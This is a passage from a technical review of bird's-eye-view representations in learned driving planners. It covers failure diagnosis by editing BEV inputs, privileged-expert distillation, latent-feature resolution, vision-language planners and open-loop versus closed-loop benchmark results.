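With blank images, VAD's object detection failed completely, but its planned paths moved only nine centimetres further from the recorded ones on average. Ego-MLP matched the full system on this measure without any images of the road. This is partly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows driving straight ahead, where continuing at the same speed is usually right. The recorded driver had also already reacted to the scene, so the car's speed and acceleration partly reflect what the driver saw.

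The blank images increased collisions and road-edge strikes by at least half each, but this harm barely shows in the distance measure. Li and colleagues introduced the road-edge measure because the usual scores did not count leaving the road. However, fewer road-edge strikes do not always mean safer driving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, so road-edge strikes fell to 1.23% even though collisions rose to 7.98%.

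Giving difficult moments more weight can make open-loop tests more informative. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds an even weaker correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results than earlier work did, and proposes weighting each error by the policy's uncertainty. This raised the correlation in CARLA by 13%. Wang and colleagues found the newer open-loop score to be a good predictor of closed-loop results, but it ranked the planner SafeDrive third out of eight, while SafeDrive ranked fifth in closed-loop tests.

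The policy in the CARLA substitution test also receives the car's speed and its own previous commands. On a recorded drive, these inputs would have come from an expert who was already slowing down or turning, and most frames would have shown a straight road. Several generators could therefore have seemed nearly harmless in an open-loop version of the test, even though the car never reached its destination with four of the five.

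## Using the image to find out why the car failed

When a policy takes a BEV image as input, a developer can look at that image after a crash. Papers often call such policies interpretable for this reason alone. A stricter test is whether the image helps the developer tell whether the BEV generator or the policy caused the failure.

### A procedure for diagnosing a failure

In a simulator, the diagnosis can take four steps:

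1. Compare the predicted BEV with the true one over the last few seconds before the failure.
2. If they differ, rewind the simulator and let the same policy continue with the true BEV. If the car now drives correctly, the error in the picture caused the failure.
3. If the predicted BEV was right, or the car fails again with the true one, look for the fault in the policy.
4. Edit the picture, for example by removing a car or moving the route, and check that the action changes as it should.

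The result of step 2 depends on how far the developer rewinds. If the policy gets the true image only half a second before a collision, even a good policy may be unable to avoid the crash. A wrong image at the moment of collision may also be a symptom, because a car that has already drifted off course gives the generator an unfamiliar view. The developer can rewind by one second, then two, then three, until switching to the true image lets the car avoid the collision. The predicted images just after that point made the failure unavoidable.

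Each replay needs repeating if the policy samples its actions at random, as the one tested by dos Santos and colleagues does. If a policy gets through a junction 30% of the time with predicted images, one success with the true image could easily be luck, but five successes in five attempts would happen by luck only 0.2% of the time.

Even when the picture is correct, the policy may not be at fault. The picture may lack a channel for something important, such as the roadside fences that PlanT 2.0 kept hitting. Another input may be wrong. In traffic, the hGAIL policy of Couto and Antonelo received three yes-or-no detection signals in addition to its generated BEV, and an error in one of them would not appear in the picture.

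On a real road, a developer cannot restart the drive from an earlier moment, and people have to label the recording to get a true BEV. The developer can still give the policy the corrected image for single frames. This shows whether the planned action changes, but not whether the car would have completed the manoeuvre.

### One left turn, step by step

Take the left turn in the east of Town02 that two cars failed to make in the CARLA substitution test.

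**Comparing the pictures.** The route channel had an IoU of 0.156 with one car's generator and 0.092 with the other's. If the drawn and true routes cover equally many pixels, the share of the true route that the drawing covers is

2 × IoU/(1 + IoU),

or 27% and 17%. These figures would fit a route that is right up to the junction and wrong after it, but also one that is misplaced all the way along, so a person has to look at the picture. Dos Santos and colleagues did, and concluded that the policy had received an ambiguous or incorrect signal about where to go.

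The same policy completed every Town02 episode on ground-truth images, so it could make this turn. However, it had used those images from the start of the episode and may have reached the junction at a different speed or position. Switching to ground-truth images just before the turn would be a cleaner test of whether the perception error caused the failure. The developer could also correct only the route channel, to check that errors in the lane boundaries were not the cause.

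A developer could edit the true BEV at the junction by pasting in the wrongly predicted route, though the study did not do this. If the car misses the turn again, the route error is enough to cause the failure. If the developer then redraws the route to go right or straight ahead, the steering should change to match. If it doesn't, the policy may be relying on its previous steering command instead.

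Even without the last step, the evidence therefore suggests that the generator caused the failure. This case was fairly easy to diagnose because the road had no other traffic and the policy had already driven the route successfully.

### When the picture is right and the policy is wrong

Perfect input lets researchers study the policy's faults separately from perception errors. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with PlanT 2.0 by editing scenes by hand and looking at the planned path and speed.

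| Edit | Correct response | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|
| Move roadworks to the opposite lane | Stay in lane | Swerves as if the roadworks were ahead |
| Remove the cones behind a roadworks sign | Go around the sign | Does not react to the sign |
| Turn the waiting car 10 to 15 degrees, with traffic oncoming | Keep waiting | Plans to drive at normal speed |
| Move the car to within 6 metres of a vehicle pulling out | Wait | Plans to drive at 36 km/h |

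The third error comes from the demonstrations. The expert began to overtake only when the road was clear, so in the training data a car at an angle nearly always had a clear road ahead. The planner learned to use the car's angle as a sign that it was safe to go, and ignored the oncoming traffic. Randomly shifting and rotating the car during training reduced this problem but did not remove it.

The planner's input showed every object in these scenes in the right place, and a person reading it would have found nothing wrong. A developer therefore cannot tell how the policy reasons just by reading its input, but can easily edit the input to test that reasoning. Such tests may find no fault, as when ChauffeurNet responded correctly after its developers removed stop signs and vehicles from its input.

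Most of the PlanT 2.0 examples cover a single scene, though the rotation test covered four. They show that the planner had learned bad rules, but not how often those rules cause crashes.

### Images for the policy and images for the viewer

Many systems called interpretable draw a BEV image that the policy never reads. Let m be the image, a the action and π the policy. If the image is the policy's only input, then

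a = π(m).

When the image is the policy's only input, two scenes with the same image must lead to the same action, or to the same action probabilities if the policy samples its actions. The image contains all the information available to the policy about the scene at that moment, although the policy may use only part of it.

In the other design, a network turns the sensor data into internal features z. The policy uses these features to choose an action, and a separate decoder d uses them to draw the image:

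a = π(z), m = d(z).

Suppose z consists of two numbers, the distance to the car ahead and the brightness of the sky. If the decoder uses only the distance and the policy uses only the brightness, the image is accurate but shows nothing that the policy used to choose its action. Real features are not so neatly divided, but the decoder may still draw a pedestrian that the policy ignores, or leave out something that the policy uses.

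*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) describes an early system of this type. The system compresses a front-camera image and a top-down lidar image into 288 numbers, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning acts on these numbers. A decoder uses the same numbers to draw a bird's-eye view of the road, route and vehicles.

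They used this BEV to diagnose two collisions in CARLA. In one, at a junction, the decoded image did not show the other vehicle, which was also hard to see in the low-resolution camera image. In the other, a vehicle was partly in the self-driving car's lane, but the decoded image showed that vehicle entirely in its own lane. They suggest that vehicles outside their lanes rarely appeared during training.

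Both diagnoses are plausible, especially because the decoder and policy share their features. But the image was not an input to the policy, so correcting it would not change how the car drove. To test either diagnosis, Chen, Li and Tomizuka would have had to change the features and see whether the car braked. They acknowledge that their method does not show how the policy makes its decisions.

They also compared the decoded and true colour values over 10,000 frames and found an average difference of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as highly accurate. But the average error can be low, just as mean IoU can be high, even when the decoded image is missing the one vehicle that explains a crash. In this 64 by 64 pixel image, a missing vehicle that covers 18 pixels can add at most 18/4,096 = 0.0044 to the error.

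*Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a similar design, in which a reinforcement learning policy acts on latent BEV features and a decoder draws the scene from them. Its evidence for interpretability is a set of decoded images from randomly selected frames, which became clearer after training in CARLA. The paper does not report an accuracy score for these images or test whether changing their content would change the driving.

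The system had fewer collisions, but this is little evidence of interpretability. In light traffic, the average collision rate over seven towns was 0.12 with six cameras, compared with 0.34 for a policy without BEV features. With three cameras it was 0.30, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra views. In Town02, the six-camera car collided in only 12% of tests, but it was on average 34 metres from its next waypoint, compared with less than 2 metres in the other towns, and its direction of travel was almost unrelated to the direction of the waypoint. The decoded images do not explain why the car failed to follow the route.

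HIIL (Hierarchical Interpretable Imitation Learning), a two-stage system from 2023, starts with a pretrained BEV model and combines BEV information with a steering angle. A developer diagnosing one of its failures would have to check both the steering angle and the BEV image.

Newer planners also produce side outputs like these. According to *GGDriver* (2026), the widely used planner TransFuser and its camera-only variant LTF have extra outputs that label the scene and detect objects on a BEV grid. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) uses an object detector to help train the BEV features, but its planner runs independently of the detector, so deleting a car from the detector's output would not change the plan.

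### Testing whether the displayed content matters

Research on explanations distinguishes those that reflect how a model reached its output from those that merely seem plausible to a person. The usual test is to change the explanation and see whether the output changes to match. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does this with driving models that write out their reasoning. Researchers can apply the same test to a model's internal features.

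In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three driving models that take vehicle positions and a map as input. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal features where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. Like a display decoder, a probe can find information that the model never uses.

To test whether the model used it, they changed the features g of one vehicle to

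g + αw,

where w is the direction in feature space that the probe associates with a chosen future position, and α sets the strength of the change. In some cases they moved the predicted position into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's own plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a behaviour cloning model, 37 of 58 for a reinforcement learning model and 40 of 64 for a larger imitation model. The information therefore often affected the plan, but in more than a third of cases the plan stayed the same. Another probe supplied the plan, so these figures describe changes inside the network and not changes in actual driving.

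Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, edited the sensor data instead. They removed a pedestrian from each of 246 real scenes and compared the plans of six published driving models before and after. Three of the models were BEV planners related to TransFuser. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. As a control, they also made the original images look as if they had been taken at night, which should not change the correct plan.

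Many of the recorded cars were stationary, so Yang and colleagues also gave the models speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. This produced 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of the pedestrian's position. The pedestrian's presence made the model change its plan noticeably and keep further away in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). On average, the lighting change moved every model's plans more than the pedestrian did.

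The results show why a detection on a display is weak evidence about the plan. An extra detection output could mark a pedestrian correctly while the planned path hardly changes. The test was open-loop and covered only 2.5 seconds, so it does not show that the models would have hit the pedestrians, since a model might have braked later.

Edits to camera images can also change more than intended. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), software meant to add a stop sign also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. By contrast, a program can erase a single vehicle from a BEV image without changing any other pixels.

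Even a clean edit can create a scene unlike the training data. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles, the models left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. A developer should therefore change one thing at a time and include a control edit, such as removing a distant parked car. If the control changes the action as much as removing the car ahead does, the developer learns little about the failure from removing the car ahead.

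### Plausible pictures, hidden uncertainty and human viewers

A wrong BEV can look normal. At another left turn in Town02, the better generators drew the route straight ahead. Someone who saw only these images would have concluded that the car was following its route correctly. The error is visible only when the images are compared with the true route, so a recording of predicted images cannot replace an independent record of the scene.

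The image may also not show how uncertain the generator's output was. The generators in that test produce masks in which each pixel is either on or off. If the cut-off is 50%, a pixel with a 51% chance of belonging to the route looks the same as one with a 99% chance. Saving the probabilities and drawing them as shades would help a developer distinguish errors far from the cut-off from those close to it.

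A driver may have only seconds to notice an error that a developer could study for hours in a recording. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator whose automated car failed to respond to six hazards and gave no warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran into it. The displays lay over the forward view and were not BEV images.

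Boxes alone raised drivers' ratings of their situational awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on ratings that ranged from 2.3 to 7. Adding the path to the boxes lowered the ratings by 0.45 points. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Drivers with greater awareness took over more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

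Showing drivers the planned path raised their trust by about 16 points, and adding the boxes brought the increase to about 21, on ratings that ran from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings after the car had failed to respond to a hazard, so the added trust was not clearly a benefit. Wang, He and colleagues left confidence scores off the display to avoid overloading the drivers, so the drivers could not see which detections were uncertain.

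## Choosing between an explicit image, learned features and no bird's-eye view

An explicit BEV image lets a developer see, correct and edit what the policy receives, but any error in the image directly affects the driving. To avoid depending on the image, a developer can use the BEV only in training, give the planner learned features instead, or leave the BEV out altogether.

### A bird's-eye view used only in training

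Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, first trained a privileged expert policy by behaviour cloning on four hours of driving by a rule-based autopilot. The expert received a ground-truth BEV image showing the road, lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. They then trained a student policy to predict the same waypoints as the expert from one forward camera image, the car's speed and a turn command. Once trained, the student drives without a BEV image, so the car needs no BEV generator.

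The advantage of training an expert first, rather than having the student imitate the autopilot directly, is that the expert can provide waypoints that a recording doesn't contain. It gives waypoints for any position the student gets into, which allows training with DAgger. It also gives waypoints for all four commands (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight on) at every moment, so one image of a junction provides four training examples. The table gives success rates on navigation routes in Town02 in new weather.

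| Training of the camera policy | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating the autopilot directly | 20 |
| Imitating the BEV expert on recorded drives | 16 |
| The same, plus the student's own drives | 64 |
| Recorded drives, with answers for all four commands | 96 |
| All four commands and the student's own drives | 100 |

The BEV expert helped only once it supplied these extra answers. The BEV helped by making such an expert easy to train, partly because a program can shift and rotate the image to create off-centre positions.

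The same study also tested the explicit design, in which one network predicted the BEV from the camera image and a second learned to drive on the predictions. In Town02 this system succeeded in 30% of drives in familiar weather and 32% in new weather. New training data with disturbed driving in a fifth of the frames raised these figures to 65% and 62%, while the student succeeded every time. The predicted images were good on validation recordings, but slightly unfamiliar views caused errors that made the driving network fail. Özsüer and colleagues had the same problem when they trained policies by reinforcement learning.

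This directly compares acting on a predicted BEV with using the BEV only in training, but the training was unequal. The student learned from its own drives and from answers for all four commands, while the system with the predicted BEV learned from neither. Without those extras, the student succeeded in only 16% of drives in new weather, half the rate of the system with the predicted BEV. A BEV generator can also learn from the policy's own drives, as hGAIL's did.

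The expert's ability also limits the student. In dense traffic on a newer version of CARLA, with collisions counted as failures, the student succeeded in 51% of Town02 drives in familiar weather and 39% in new weather. The BEV expert succeeded in only 46% and 45%, and the autopilot in 60% and 59%. On empty roads in new weather, the expert succeeded in every drive and the student in 70%, so changes in appearance still affected the student's camera policy.

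### Copying more than the expert's actions

Roach, whose BEV channels appeared earlier, learned by reinforcement learning and therefore didn't inherit the autopilot's faults. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a student with a single wide-angle camera. Their most successful training loss for new towns and weather was

KL(π_expert ‖ π_student) + λ‖j_expert − j_student‖².

The first term measures the difference between the expert's and the student's probabilities for every possible steering and acceleration command. From this, the student learns how acceptable the alternatives to the chosen action are. In the second term, j stands for the 256 internal numbers from which each network computes its action, and λ is a weight. Roach's numbers cannot depend on rain or textures, since the BEV image doesn't show them. To reproduce these numbers from camera images, the student has to learn to ignore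 rain and textures too.

The table gives success rates in dense traffic for this student and for one that imitated the autopilot's actions.

| Expert | Familiar town and weather (%) | New weather (%) | New town (%) | New town and weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 88 | 29 | 32 | 28 |
| Roach | 86 | 82 | 78 | 78 |

The two students were equally good in familiar conditions, so the difference is in transfer. Part of this difference comes from a fault in CARLA, which drew puddles incorrectly after rain. Reflections from these puddles often made the autopilot's student stop. The fault doesn't explain the 46-point gap in the new town with familiar weather. Roach had trained in Town02, but its student had never seen images from there.

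In lighter traffic, in a new town with new weather, the autopilot's student had a driving score of 43. Imitating Roach's actions raised it to 66, matching the action probabilities raised it to 79, and matching the internal numbers as well raised it to 88. The autopilot itself scored 79. But matching the internal numbers helped in this test only when the relevant part of the student's network also received the turn command. Roach's image shows the route, and the student could not reproduce that information without the command.

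### Limiting the expert to what the student can see

A privileged expert may also react to things that are hidden from the student. Let s be the true scene and o the student's observation. A student that imitates the expert π\* perfectly learns

π(a | o) = Σ P(s | o) π\*(a | s),

where the sum runs over all scenes that would look the same to the student. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian who is about to step out in one of every 100 such scenes. The expert brakes in that scene and drives past at full speed in the other 99. The student then learns to brake at random 1% of the time. A careful driver would slow down a little every time, but the expert never demonstrates this.

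Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, changed a rule-based CARLA expert to reduce this mismatch. Their expert

- ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and takes darkness and weather into account when judging what the student can see
- brakes near visible hazards instead of relying only on exact speeds to predict collisions
- drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain
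- leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a lane.

They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data. On Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes about two kilometres long, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. Both scores are averages over three training runs, and the gain is well above the variation between runs. The old and new experts both score 73, so the student improved because the demonstrations were easier to imitate.

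Nguyen and colleagues also changed how the student receives the route. The old network added the next route point after processing the scene, just before calculating the path. The student would steer towards the point even if an obstacle stood in the way, and its path became unusable if the point was far away or behind the car. Feeding the point into the planner together with the scene features raised the score to 40.7, and adding the previous and following route points raised it to 42.1. The second gain is within the variation between runs, but a two-point gain on another benchmark suggests that it is real. With more data, extra sensors and a larger image network, the student reached 62.

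It transferred poorly to a new town. In Town13, on routes averaging 12 kilometres, its normalised driving score was 14.7 when the training data included the town and 4.0 when it didn't. PlanT 2.0 also lost more than half of its score there when its training data left out the town, even though its input was exact.

For real-world benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues trained a camera-only version on real recordings, with and without added data from CARLA. The table compares it with a small network that receives data on the car's own motion but no images. The reference is a human driver on NAVSIM v1 and the Waymo benchmark, and a planner with exact scene data on NAVSIM v2.

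| Benchmark | No images | Real data only | With CARLA data | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 65.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 94.5 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 31.4 | 51.3 |
| Waymo end-to-end driving | 7.31 | 7.51 | 7.76 | 8.10 |

The gains from CARLA are consistent but small. They also don't show that limiting the expert helps on real roads, because Nguyen and colleagues used only CARLA's perception labels here. They left out the expert's driving because its style differs from human driving. All three benchmarks are open-loop or only approximate a closed loop.

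### Learned features and planning gradients

The student in these experiments is descended from TransFuser (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022), a planner that uses latent BEV features. TransFuser processes camera images in one branch of the network and a top-down lidar grid covering 32 by 32 metres in another. Attention layers connect the branches at four stages, so the grid features for a junction can include information about a traffic light in the image.

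At the end, the original TransFuser condenses each branch into 512 numbers, adds the two sets together and reduces the result to 64. A small recurrent network takes these 64 numbers and the goal position, and outputs four waypoints. The planner therefore receives no image or grid. Later versions give it the grid features directly.

Because every step is differentiable, driving errors can correct the perception. If θ stands for the perception weights, F for the features, w for the waypoints and L for the driving loss, then

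dL/dθ = (dL/dw) · (dw/dF) · (dF/dθ).

Suppose the planned path runs into a parked car because the features hardly distinguish the car from the road. Training then adjusts θ to make the difference clearer. With an explicit BEV, training the policy usually can't correct the image generator in this way, either because the generator is frozen or because the cut-off that turns probabilities into on-or-off pixels has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. A developer could pass the probabilities to the policy instead, which would let the gradient through. But training might then use shades of grey to encode information that helps the policy and misleads people who read the image.

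The driving loss provides little information per example, because its target is four waypoints, or eight numbers, whereas even TransFuser's reduced road map has 4,096 labelled cells. Chitta and colleagues therefore also train the network to predict depth and object categories in the camera image, and the road map and vehicle positions in the BEV. Without any of these extra tasks, the driving score on an earlier version of Longest6 was 44.3. Three training runs with all the tasks scored between 49.5 and 56.7, and removing one task at a time left the score within that range. The extra labels probably help, but the result without them comes from a single training run. Scores also vary between tests of the same trained model, and one TransFuser scored from 44 to 59 on the same routes.

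### How much detail the planner should receive

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) tests how the resolution of latent BEV features affects driving. Its six-camera system, BevAD, produces a 100 by 100 grid of cells, and the planner uses attention to choose among them. Holtz and colleagues hid the cells furthest to the left and right and merged the rest into square patches. The table gives results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes that each contain one difficult situation.

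| Grid given to the planner | Success (%) | Driving score | Open-loop error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36.4 | 66.9 | 1.45 |
| 100 × 60 | 42.0 | 72.4 | 1.53 |
| 50 × 30 | 48.2 | 75.0 | 1.43 |
| 25 × 15 | 57.4 | 82.6 | 1.43 |
| 20 × 12 | 40.9 | 66.4 | 1.73 |

Reducing the number of cells from 10,000 to 375 raised the success rate by 21 percentage points but hardly changed the open-loop error, so a developer who tuned the resolution on recordings would have missed the improvement. Reducing the number slightly further, to 240, lost most of the gain.

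Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner with the full grid had memorised landmarks from the training drives. Its attention often went to distant or hidden cells irrelevant to the situation. When they hid the side cells only during the test, without retraining, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 41.4%. This result supports their explanation particularly well because it means that information from those cells had been making the driving worse.

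A large grid also makes it harder for attention to single out one cell. If the relevant cell's match score is 6 higher than that of all the others, its weight among N cells is

e⁶/(e⁶ + N − 1).

This is 4% for 10,000 cells and 52% for 375. Training can produce larger differences in score, but only from the driving examples.

In these comparisons, the BEV network was trained on object detection and stayed frozen while the planner trained, so the improvement came from restricting the planner's input, not from planning gradients. An explicit BEV image also restricts the input, since it leaves out shop fronts and other landmarks that a planner could memorise. This is an argument for explicit images, although Holtz and colleagues did not test one.

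Compression is a disadvantage at higher speeds, where the planner needs information from far ahead. Its benefit was also smaller on real recordings. On NAVSIM v1, BevAD scored 86.6 with patches and 85.6 without them.

Predicting a path and a speed separately, instead of a position for each future moment, also raised the success rate from 51.7% to 57.4% and reduced failures caused by a badly planned path. Holtz and colleagues also tried a diffusion planner, which can generate several plans for the same scene. With small datasets it did slightly worse than a planner that produces only one. But it kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset, while the single-plan planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes.

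### Whether planners still need labels from above

In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (October 2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested whether pretrained vision models can replace BEV labels. During training, they made each planner's internal features resemble those of a frozen vision model. The finished planner doesn't need the vision model, so it runs as fast as before. The table shows the effect on three camera planners. HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator built from real camera recordings, and none of the planners had trained in it.

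| Planner | BEV labels in training | NAVSIM v2 | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Yes | 83.6 → 89.0 | 22.1 → 24.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 84.5 → 91.9 | 22.2 → 28.6 |
| RAP, reimplemented | No | 72.8 → 83.7 | 7.3 → 10.3 |

All three planners improved on both benchmarks. Using a vision model with random weights instead lowered the NAVSIM scores of the two planners tested by more than 1.5 points, so the gains depend on what the vision model had learned.

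They then trained TransFuser without its BEV segmentation and vehicle detection labels. Without a vision model, removing the labels lowered the NAVSIM score from 83.6 to 82.6. Across five vision models, the highest score was 89.3 with the labels and 89.1 without them, but the lowest was 88.8 with them and 86.4 without. The labels therefore add little with a suitable vision model, but they reduce the loss from a poor choice. A version of DiffusionDrive without BEV labels scored 92.3, the highest in the study's comparison with recent planners.

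These experiments are stronger evidence against the need for BEV labels than against the need for a BEV. TransFuser keeps its top-down branch even without those labels. Traffic in NAVSIM also doesn't react to the car, so the label comparison gives little evidence of how errors build up over a drive.

The closed-loop results look better for the planners with BEV labels, since RAP scored far below DiffusionDrive and TransFuser in HUGSIM. But RAP also chooses its path differently, and the reimplementation left out the original data augmentation. The order was reversed on NAVSIM's hard scenes, where RAP scored 49.2, DiffusionDrive 35.8 and TransFuser 31.7.

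### Planners without a bird's-eye view

A vision-language-action model starts from a model pretrained on images and text and learns to output driving actions. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that won the 2024 CARLA challenge, uses a single front camera. The table compares its Bench2Drive results with those of planners that use latent BEV features. The results come from the studies by Holtz and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues.

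| Planner | Scene input | Expert in the training data | Driving score | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | BEV features, cameras | Think2Drive | 45.8 | 16.4 |
| SimLingo | Camera image, no BEV | PDM-Lite | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| TransFuser v5 | BEV features, camera and lidar | PDM-Lite | 83.5 | 67.3 |
| BevAD, SimLingo's routes | BEV features, cameras | PDM-Lite | 80.6 | 55.3 |
| BevAD, more routes | BEV features, cameras | PDM-Lite | 88.1 | 72.7 |
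| TransFuser v6 | BEV features, cameras | LEAD | 91.6 | 79.5 |
| TransFuser v6 | BEV features, cameras, lidar and radar | LEAD | 95.2 | 86.8 |

The fairest comparison is between SimLingo and the version of BevAD that learned from the same routes and expert. SimLingo, which does not use a BEV, had a success rate 12 percentage points higher. SimLingo also matched TransFuser v5, which has a lidar as well as a camera. On the longer Longest6 v2 routes, SimLingo scored 22 and TransFuser v5 scored 23.

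Planners with BEV features have the highest scores in the table, but they also had a better-suited expert or more data. Adding routes raised BevAD's success rate by 17 points, more than the gap between SimLingo and either of the BEV planners trained on comparable data. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer one kind of input. It also includes no planner that acts on an explicit predicted BEV, and it doesn't measure transfer to new towns, because the test towns also appear in the training data.

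Waymo developed ChauffeurNet, which plans from a hand-designed BEV image, and later published EMMA, which uses a large multimodal model to plan from camera images without a BEV image. EMMA is a research model, so it is not evidence of what Waymo's robotaxis use.

### Giving the bird's-eye view to a language model

Other researchers combine language models with a BEV. *BEVLM* (Monninger, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a BEV already contains the relation between an object in the left camera and one in the front camera. A vision-language model usually processes each camera image separately, so it has to infer that relation.

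The test used multiple-choice questions about the positions and distances of objects seen by different cameras. A small language model answered 50 of 119 questions correctly (42.0%) with features from the individual images, and 73 (61.3%) with bird's-eye-view (BEV) features from the same image network. A pretrained image encoder about ten times larger, fine-tuned for the task, reached 74 (62.2%). The BEV features therefore made up for a much smaller encoder but had no advantage over a large one. For questions about a single camera view, they improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

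Monninger and colleagues also used the language model to improve the BEV features. They had the model answer safety questions from these features and used its errors to adjust the BEV network. This raised the safety scores of the planners UniAD and VAD by up to 28.2% in closed-loop tests of dangerous situations.

A vision-language model can also receive a picture. *BEV-VLM* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compresses latent BEV features from cameras and lidar to three numbers per cell, displays them as red, green and blue, and draws the lanes from a detailed map on top. A person can read the lanes but not the colours underneath, which have no clear meaning.

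On nuScenes recordings, the planned path was on average 0.15 metres from the recorded one, or 0.27 metres without the detailed map. EMMA, which had only camera images, averaged 0.32 metres. This was an open-loop test, and Ego-MLP, the small network without images, had reached 0.35 metres on a similar measure.

The average error with the map is also surprisingly low, at 0.18 metres after three seconds. A car at 10 m/s covers 30 metres in that time, so the model would have to predict its average speed to within 0.6%. A static map does not show how hard the driver is about to accelerate or brake, and it is unclear where the model would get such precise information. The figure needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

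The closed-loop evidence for this approach is better. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bird's-Eye-View Informed Reasoning Driver*, give a vision-language model an explicit BEV image with lanes, vehicles, recent movements, obstacles, traffic lights and the route. They argue that a picture lets the model use what it learned from internet images, whereas special features would first have to be translated for it. The model, BIRDriver, outputs at most three points that the car should drive through, and a conventional learned planner, PLUTO, turns them into a complete path.

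Language models are poor at writing exact coordinates because normal training treats every symbol as equally important. An error in the first digit of 12.34 moves the point by metres, and an error in the last digit by centimetres. BIRDriver's training therefore gives earlier digits more weight. If the model writes 12.34 as five symbols, their weights are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. BIRDriver also trains PLUTO with random errors in the points, as large on average as the language model's errors.

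On InterPlan, a closed-loop benchmark of rare situations such as getting past a stalled vehicle, BIRDriver scored 13.0% higher than PLUTO alone. BIRDriver had exact scene data for both its bird's-eye-view image and its planner, so the gain might shrink with a predicted image.

Speed is another obstacle for language models in cars. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that produces about 20 plans per second, or 10 if it also writes out its reasoning, with about a third of the delay of earlier driving language models. The paper also reports the best InterPlan result yet for a learned planner, so BIRDriver may no longer lead that benchmark.

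### The argument from scale

The case against hand-chosen representations is that people cannot list everything a driver might need to know. Each new channel needs a definition, labels and a generator that can predict it. A model that learns from enough raw data can find the useful distinctions itself. Jaeger and colleagues had to draw emergency lights as special boxes in their BEV image. BevAD had no such channel, but with more training data it learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

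Pretraining strengthens this case. Camera-based models can learn from the large collections of captioned images on the web, but Monninger and colleagues point out that BEV networks cannot, because those images lack top-down geometry. The October 2026 results suggest that such pretraining can replace nearly all the benefit of BEV labels. This matters most to a company with many cars, since it can collect driving recordings far more cheaply than it can label them.

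Much of this evidence supports learned features without ruling out a BEV. BevAD learned about emergency vehicles with a top-down grid, and its results improved when the planner received less detail. More data didn't help every design equally, since the single-answer planner's gains shrank as data increased. Nguyen and colleagues' student gained over 11 points from better demonstrations without more data.

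The data also has to cover the places where the car will drive. Recordings from Town13 more than tripled the student's score there. A company that operates in a few cities can collect such recordings, but a small research group usually can't. For that group, a simulator that draws perfect BEV images for free is still valuable, even if the finished policy uses only cameras.

Scale also does not make a policy easier to check. An explicit BEV still allows cleaner edits than camera images or learned features. A developer who needs such edits to test a policy may accept somewhat worse driving, but none of these studies measures how much worse it would be. Measuring this would require comparing a policy that uses an explicit predicted BEV with a modern pretrained camera policy, both trained on the same drives and tested in closed loop in a new town.
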